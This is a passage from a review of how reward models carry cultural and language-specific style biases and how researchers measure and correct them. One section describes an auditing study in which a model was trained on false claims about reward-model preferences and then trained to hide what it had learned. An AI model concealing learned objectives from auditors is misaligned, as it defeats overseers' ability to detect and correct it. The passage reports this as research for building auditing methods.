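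Yuan and colleagues also used a general Skywork reward model to train a small Qwen policy. Its score on their own test rose from 3.27 to 3.52, but its CultureForest score fell from 56.2 to 24.0. Training with the culture-specific reward model raised both scores. Testing on only one benchmark can therefore miss serious damage, although a drop this large might also involve a change in the form of the answers.

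### Writing cultural criteria before judging

The CARB researchers also tried to improve reward models with a method called Think-as-Locals. It trains a generative reward model to write criteria for a good answer, compare two answers against them and then give a verdict. Two rewards guide the training:

verdict reward = +1 if the verdict is correct, −1 if it is wrong

criteria reward = probability of the correct verdict after the written reasoning − its probability without the reasoning

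The second reward favours reasoning that makes the correct verdict more likely. Removing the verdict reward reduced accuracy the most, while removing the criteria reward made the length of the written reasoning more erratic.

On CARB's Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 62.6% to 78.8% and the 32-billion-parameter version from 71.4% to 84.3%. Both models' accuracy on M-RewardBench rose by about 3 points. The Gemma, Llama and Mistral models gained less on CARB. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 42.7% to 49.9%. In the perturbation test, the trained model was more sensitive to changes of fact and less sensitive to surface changes than the original.

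Most of the improvement probably comes from the training data. About 45% of the 34,652 examples were material that the researchers had set aside while building CARB, so the model was trained on the kind of question in the test. When the researchers retrained RM-R1, an existing reasoning reward model, on comparable data, its CARB accuracy rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, only 3.3 points below Think-as-Locals.

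One of the paper's examples also suggests that the trained model does better because of knowledge rather than better criteria. The question is whether guests in China usually arrive on time or slightly late. The untrained model chose the answer that said late, and the trained model chose the one that said on time, which the benchmark counts as correct. The trained model's criteria were accuracy (60%), relevance (30%) and completeness (10%), which would suit a question about any country. It got the answer right because its account of the custom matched the benchmark's.

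### Who decides what is appropriate?

GPT-4o turned facts into questions for CARB, translated English material into the other languages and helped check the finished set. Qwen3-235B, the top-scoring judge, also supplied some of the candidate answers, so it may have judged some of its own writing.

Students also checked the material, reading the original sources with the help of translations, but they were not a sample of people from each culture. On 200 sets of answers per culture, they agreed 72% of the time on whether the answers marked right were appropriate and 81% of the time on whether those marked wrong were incorrect. When GPT-4o checked the whole benchmark, the figures were 65% and 85%. Some of the errors behind a leading score of 76% may therefore come from doubtful answers that were marked right.

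How reliably language models can check cultural content depends on the culture and the question. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared how Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator scored answers. The two agreed closely on language quality (a weighted kappa of 0.83) but hardly at all on two other criteria (0.11 and 0.10), where Gemini's average scores were about ten times the annotator's.

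In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), GPT-5.5's ratings of stories correlated at 0.70 with those of Hausa representatives but only 0.28 with those of amaXhosa representatives. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two leading judges agreed well with human annotators on cultural items from South Korea, Japan, Spain, the United States and Germany (kappas of 0.72 and 0.77). GPT-4o's checks may therefore be reasonable for CARB's German questions but less so for its Iraqi ones.

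However, CARB doesn't report Iraqi results separately. It groups Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan under Arabic, Spain and Mexico under Spanish, and the United States and Britain under English. A reward model that was accurate for Spain but inaccurate for Mexico would receive one middling score for Spanish.

### Different countries, one language

Preferences collected in one language from several countries help separate the effects of culture from those of language. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used English conversations from PRISM, the preference dataset about values, to adapt two reward models to people in Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, with a separate version for each country.

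Their method begins with an ordinary "global" reward model. It drops pairs on which this model clearly agrees with the country's annotators, since they teach it nothing new. It then gives less weight to pairs on which the two disagree strongly, in case the annotator made a mistake or held an extreme view:

weight = the smaller of 1 and e^((global score of preferred answer − global score of rejected answer) / β)

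With β at 1, a pair gets half weight if the global model scores the rejected answer 0.7 points higher than the chosen one, and 5% weight if the gap is 3 points.

The small DeBERTa reward model predicted people's choices with an average accuracy of 58.6%. Ordinary training on each country's data raised this to 62.1%, and the new method raised it to 63.4%. For the larger Tülu 3, the corresponding figures were 62.6%, 62.9% and at best 63.0%. The new method's largest gain over ordinary training was nearly 7 points, for Mexico, but the percentages imply a test set of 122 pairs, so this gain amounts to about eight choices.

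Even these gains may not reflect culture. The method treats disagreement with the global model as a sign of a distinctive preference, but the global model can be wrong. In one example the method retained, a Canadian asked whether they were too old to learn Japanese. They preferred a reply that addressed the question to one that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the chatbot were the user. The global model strongly favoured the second reply, but a preference for the first isn't distinctively Canadian.

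A better test of cultural differences would be to train one model on Chilean choices and another on the same number of Canadian choices, then evaluate both on both countries. If each model did best on its own country's choices, that would show that the countries' preferences differ. As Oh, Deepak and colleagues also caution, countries contain many cultures, and preferences expressed in English may not carry over to Spanish in Mexico or Hebrew in Israel.

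Developers could also describe the user's values to the reward model without retraining it. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built user profiles from the World Values Survey and added style preferences, such as for short or warm answers. Without a profile, the evaluators leaned towards secular values and wordy, confident writing. With a full profile of about 200 statements, the best evaluator chose the matching answer just under 75% of the time. When the profile contained only the relevant statements, it did so more than 99% of the time, but the team had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition.

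When values and style favoured different answers, the evaluators tended to choose the one favoured by style. A bias towards long answers could therefore outweigh the information a reward model is given about a user's culture.

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) varied culture and language separately for six LLM judges that can read images. Five American and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, rated 626 pictures of food, clothing and buildings in response to questions of taste. Ratings were consistent within each group but almost unrelated between the groups (a correlation of −0.12), partly because the researchers had chosen many of the pictures to divide the groups. The groups still agreed on which culture each picture showed.

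Telling a judge to answer as an American or a Chinese person moved its ratings in the expected direction, though usually not far enough. Switching the prompt between English and Chinese changed the judges' correlations with people's ratings by less than 0.06. If text reward models behave the same way, a prompt in Chinese would do little to make them apply Chinese norms, and stating that the user lives in China would do more.

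## How can language-specific biases be found and reduced?

Researchers can find a language-specific style bias by scoring minimal pairs in each language and comparing the results with native speakers' choices. Reducing one is harder because most available corrections come from work in English, and they usually aim to remove a style effect completely, which can also remove a preference that readers really have.

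### A short audit

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a reward model overvalues lists in English and in Korean. An audit could go like this:

1. Native speakers of each language answer the same everyday requests. They write each answer in plain paragraphs, then set out the same wording as a list, then make a third version that is plain but contains a factual error.
2. The reward model scores all three versions.
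3. The developer averages the gap between the list version and the plain one, and calculates a margin of error.
4. Other native speakers choose between the plain version and each of the other two.

The writers should work in their own language because translated answers keep the structure of the English originals.

For the average gap, the 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × standard deviation of the gaps / √(number of pairs)

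The numbers below are invented, with 200 requests per language and a standard deviation of 1.4 points:

| Invented example | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained by using a list | 0.60 ± 0.19 | 0.50 ± 0.19 |
| Points lost for a factual error | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward model's ratio (list / error) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Speakers who choose the list | 60% | 45% |
| Speakers who choose the correct version over the error | 85% | 85% |
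| Speakers' ratio (list / error) | 0.23 | −0.12 |

The speakers' ratio comes from converting each percentage to the score lead that would produce it under the Bradley-Terry formula, ln(p / (1 − p)). A 60% share corresponds to a lead of 0.41, 45% to −0.20 and 85% to 1.73.

The reward model deducts only half as much for an error in Korean as in English, so a list makes up for half an error in Korean but less than a third of one in English. An audit that checked only the first row would miss this difference, because 0.60 and 0.50 are well within each other's margins. The English ratio is close to the English readers' own, but the Korean ratio has the opposite sign from the Korean readers', because these readers slightly prefer paragraphs.

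The ratios need margins of error too, and the simple formula doesn't cover them. Bootstrapping, which Fein and colleagues use for their intervals, can provide them. A program draws 200 requests at random from the 200 available, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It should draw whole requests instead of single votes, because three people's votes on the same pair aren't independent.

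Detecting small differences between languages takes a lot of data. With 200 requests per language, the difference in the first row is 0.10, with a margin of error of 0.27. Narrowing that margin to 0.2 would take about 380 requests per language.

### Looking for biases nobody thought to test

An audit like this can only find biases that someone has thought of. Few people would think to check whether a reward model gives higher scores to Spanish answers that mention a colour, which is one of the 52 biases that Marks and colleagues invented for auditing research. Another of the 52 is a penalty for English loanwords in Hindi.

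Marks and colleagues trained a language model on false claims about what reward models prefer, then trained it to conceal what it had learned, so that auditors could practise finding something the researchers knew was there. Some teams failed to find it even after tens of hours.

*Diff Mining* tests a cheaper way to search. It compares a trained model with the model it started from, using ordinary text that has nothing to do with the biases. At each position in the text, both models give every possible next token a logit, the raw number that they convert into a probability. The method calculates

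difference = logit in the trained model − logit in the original model

and records the 100 tokens with the largest increases. Tokens that make this list at many positions hint at what the training was about.

One pass over English web text with a Llama 3.3 70B copy of the auditing model found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "Chocolate" matched a supposed preference for recipes containing it, and "Hindi" matched the bias against loanwords. The Spanish bias appeared only when the researchers switched to Spanish or multilingual text. In one multilingual collection, "color" ranked first and words such as "verde" ranked close behind, while none of the 52 tokens listed for English text names a colour. An auditor who searches only in English could therefore miss a bias confined to another language.

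The result is less impressive than "a third" sounds, because the researchers matched the tokens against a list they already had. An auditor who saw the token "Hindi" would know to look at Hindi, but not that the problem is loanwords or which way the bias goes. The model was also trained on claims that name the biases, whereas a real reward model learns from preferences, which don't describe them.

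A classifier reward model has no next-token logits to compare, but developers could compare a policy before and after training with the reward model. If words for "certainly" became much more common in Korean text but not in English text, the difference would be worth testing with minimal pairs.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

After finding a bias, developers can try to correct the existing reward model instead of training a new one. The per-language offset described earlier changes only the overall level of scores, so style effects need a different correction.

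Fein and colleagues edit the internal state from which a classifier reward model calculates its score. For length, they take correct answers to maths problems in a concise and a padded version, and calculate

p = average state for padded answers − average state for concise answers

They scale p to a length of 1 and remove that direction from the state h of every new answer:

corrected h = h − α (p · h) p

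Here p · h measures how far the state points in the "padded" direction, and α sets how much of it to remove. With α at 1, nothing is left in that direction. In a typical classifier, the score is a weighted sum w · h, so the correction amounts to

corrected score = score − α (p · h)(w · p)

The last factor, w · p, is the number of points the reward model gives for each unit of apparent padding. It is positive if the model rewards padding and negative if it penalizes padding, so the same procedure corrects both biases.

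The correction reduced the length bias in both directions. On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, the old reward model that favored long answers. It rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had given padded answers lower scores. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

It also helped when reward models chose the best of 64 answers to a maths problem. Across five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and score among answers to the same problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the models chose correct answers slightly more often (62.8%, up from 62.1%).

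Removing a direction for hedging made all five models penalise phrases like "I'm not entirely sure" less. But a related correction, for stated levels of confidence, needed a different strength for each model. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the confidence that Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured and the correctness of its choice from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full strength cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half strength left it unchanged.

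Fein and colleagues couldn't use the method to reduce sycophancy, or agreement with users' wrong suggestions, without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other damage. Agreement and correctness seem to share a direction inside these models, so removing one also removes part of the other.

The main tests were all in English. In the formula, the weights w are the same for every language, so whether the correction works in Korean depends on whether padding a Korean answer moves the state along the same direction p. Developers can check this without preference data by calculating p · h for concise and padded Korean answers. If padding raises p · h as much as it does in English, the English correction should carry over. If p · h hardly changes, the correction will miss the bias and may subtract something useful.

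There are reasons to doubt that it always would. Even within English, the researchers fitted a new length direction for general chat prompts instead of reusing the one from maths, because the best direction depends on the data. Their hedging direction comes from an English phrase at the start of the answer, but Japanese speakers often hedge at the end of the sentence, with かもしれません ("it may be that"), which the reward model might represent quite differently.

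### Switching off formatting features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, make a finer cut with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a much longer list of numbers, called features, almost all of which are zero for any given token. It then has to rebuild the original state from that list. Its training balances two goals:

loss = error in the rebuilt state + λ × total activity of the features

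The second term keeps most features off, which encourages each one to stand for something specific. The autoencoders in this study turn 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which about 34 to 50 are active at a time in the layers used. One feature responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type.

To find the formatting features, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with markdown and then remove the markup without changing the words. They ranked features by how much more active each was on the markdown versions, favouring those that responded consistently. Whenever the reward model scored an answer, they set the top ten features to zero and rebuilt the model's internal state from what remained. Most of the highest-ranked features were in the first few layers, where models tend to process the surface of a text.

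On RM-Bench, which pairs plain correct answers with detailed or formatted wrong ones, this raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 points across six Llama-based reward models. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on easy comparisons, as expected when a model can no longer use formatting as a shortcut, and by 1 point when both answers had the same style.

These are the results for one of the six, an older Skywork model, along with a cruder method that subtracts the average difference between markdown and plain text from the internal states:

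| Method | Easy | Same style | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| Subtracting the average difference | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |
| Switching off ten features | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |

The cruder method made the reward model strongly prefer the plainer answer, whether or not it was right. Sun and colleagues conclude that a correction has to separate the features first. That conclusion is too strong, because Fein and colleagues removed a single direction with little loss of accuracy. The failed method subtracts the same amount from every answer, even one with no formatting, while Fein and colleagues' method removes only as much of the direction as each answer contains.

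The feature method reduced the gap between easy and hard comparisons from 42 points to 27. Length may explain much of the remaining gap, because removing the response to markdown does not correct for length.

Sun and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of politeness on an actual reward model, using a small set of 200 pairs. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers in maths and code lowered the same Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, a drop of nine pairs. Switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

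The reported tests don't include other languages, but the formatting correction has a good chance of carrying over. The features it targets respond to symbols such as double asterisks, which look the same in Korean and English answers. A correction for politeness is much less likely to carry over. A feature that responds to "glad to help" has no obvious connection to a polite Korean verb ending, and an autoencoder trained on little Korean might not have a feature for that ending.

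Another difficulty is that the right number of features to switch off may differ between languages. Features found on the Skywork model also reduced formatting bias in five other reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, raising their hard accuracy by 1 to 28 points. But in Tülu 3, which gained the most, accuracy on same-style comparisons dropped from 73.8% to 63.4%. The models shared the features but relied on them to different degrees, so the right number to switch off differed too. A single reward model could likewise rely on the same feature more in one language than in another.

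### A length penalty for each language

Developers can also correct the scores before they become training data. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this in five languages and reports the effect in each.

They started with a Llama 3 policy trained on English preferences, which also served as an implicit reward model. The policy wrote ten answers to each prompt in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French, and each answer received the score

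score = β × log(probability in the trained model / probability in the original model) − α × length

For non-English answers, the probabilities were calculated by pairing each answer with the English prompt and an instruction to reply in the answer's language. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair.

The penalty α is different for each language. Yang and colleagues chose the value that brought the average length of preferred and rejected answers as close together as possible:

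α for a language = the value that minimises |average length of preferred answers − average length of rejected answers|

Fitting α separately also deals with the problem of measuring length across scripts.

To isolate the effect of the penalty, they trained the policy for one round with it and one round without it. GPT-4 then compared the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-adjusted win rate discounts wins that the judge may have awarded for length:

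| Language | Adjusted win rate before training | Without penalty | With penalty | Gain from penalty | Change in raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.2% | 16.8% | 20.5% | +3.7 | −0.7 |
| Spanish | 11.3% | 14.0% | 14.5% | +0.5 | −1.6 |
| Russian | 11.1% | 15.0% | 16.0% | +1.0 | −2.5 |
| German | 10.2% | 12.8% | 14.5% | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| French | 11.6% | 12.7% | 17.1% | +4.4 | +0.4 |

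The penalty helped in every language by the adjusted measure, although the gain in Spanish is small enough to be noise. In English, training without the penalty left the adjusted result slightly worse than it was before. Answers averaged 1,695 characters before training, 2,474 after training without the penalty, and 2,024 after training with it. These averages cover all five languages, so they don't show whether French gained more because its answers had been growing faster.

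Languages can still affect one another when each has its own penalty, because one policy learns from all of them. In another experiment, which replaced the four European languages with Bengali, Swahili and Thai, the adjusted win rate for English fell from 22.0% to 17.7% in the second round, while the raw rate rose from 24.5% to 32.1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that length preferences from the other languages may have spilled over into English.

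They also tried to reduce language-specific bias by translating every answer into English and scoring the translation, but this failed. The resulting preferences agreed with GPT-4o's on only 46 to 48% of pairs in the four other languages, no better than guessing, compared with 61 to 69% when the answers stayed in their original language. An implicit reward depends on the probability of the exact words, which translation replaces.

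### Training on many languages

The last approach is to train a better evaluator. Anugraha and colleagues trained mR3, a generative reward model, on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. About 95% of the examples are in 26 well-resourced languages, while 22 of the languages with the fewest resources have 34 examples in total. Over half of the data concerns safety.

The written criteria also originated in English. When a dataset had none, GPT-4.1 wrote them in English, then translated them for the versions of the training data that used the answer's language. If those criteria reflect English ideas of a good answer, training on them could spread those ideas to other languages.

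To compare languages for instructions and reasoning, Anugraha and colleagues prepared the same examples in three versions: both in English, both in the answer's language, and instructions in the answer's language with reasoning in English. They kept only examples that the teacher model judged correctly in all three versions. The all-English version gave the highest accuracy, and the mixed version was close behind. The version entirely in the answer's language was the least accurate but improved the most with training, and it ended up more accurate than the untrained model had been in English.

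Comparisons with English-trained judges show small gains. IndoPref is the most relevant test here, because native speakers of Indonesian made the choices:

| Judge | Training as a judge | MM-Eval (18 languages) | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | English | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 72 languages | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| Nemotron 49B | English | 75.5% | 69.6% |
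| Nemotron 49B | Multilingual | 76.3% | 68.4% |

mR3 agreed with Indonesian speakers 1.5 points more often than the English-trained R3 did. But this version of R3 learned from about 4,000 examples and mR3 from 100,000, so the gain may come from the amount of data as much as from its languages. The multilingual Nemotron did slightly worse than the English one on IndoPref, which suggests that adding languages doesn't automatically bring a judge closer to the speakers of any one of them.

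These tests cover many languages, but they measure accuracy, not style bias. A judge that understands Indonesian answers better could agree with more of the Indonesian choices and still overvalue length. Running the audit above on mR3 and an English-only model trained on the same number of examples would show whether multilingual training changes the style effects.

Such biases could be easier to spot if the reward model reasons in the local language. Native speakers rated the logic of mR3's local-language reasoning 2.67 out of 3, compared with 2.05 for the untrained model's. A Korean reader would notice if the Korean reasoning repeatedly listed detail as a strength, although the reasons a model gives don't always determine its verdict.

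### Matching readers instead of removing the effect

The methods for correcting length and formatting biases mostly push the effect of style towards zero. But Zilinskas and colleagues found that French voters liked some bold type, and liked extra length when answers were short, so removing both effects from a French reward model could make it match French readers' preferences less well.

In the invented audit, the same correction would help in one language and do harm in another. Removing the list effect completely would bring the reward model's ratio to 0 in both Korean and English. Korean readers' ratio is −0.12, so the mismatch would shrink from 0.62 to 0.12. English readers' ratio is 0.23, so the mismatch would grow from 0.07 to 0.23.

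A partial correction could do better. If removing a share α of the direction reduces the style effect by the same share, the value that matches readers is

α = 1 − (speakers' ratio / reward model's ratio)

This gives about 0.2 for English and 1.2 for Korean, where the correction has to push the bias past zero to produce a slight preference for paragraphs. The length penalty could work the same way, with α chosen to match the length gap in native speakers' votes instead of eliminating it. The target for sycophancy on questions of fact should stay at zero, whatever readers prefer.

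Developers should then repeat the audit on new requests, checking other features as well as the corrected one. Fein and colleagues warn that style features in preference data are correlated with quality and with one another, so correcting for one feature can redirect a bias instead of removing it. For example, a reward model that no longer favours lists in Korean might start to favour longer responses.
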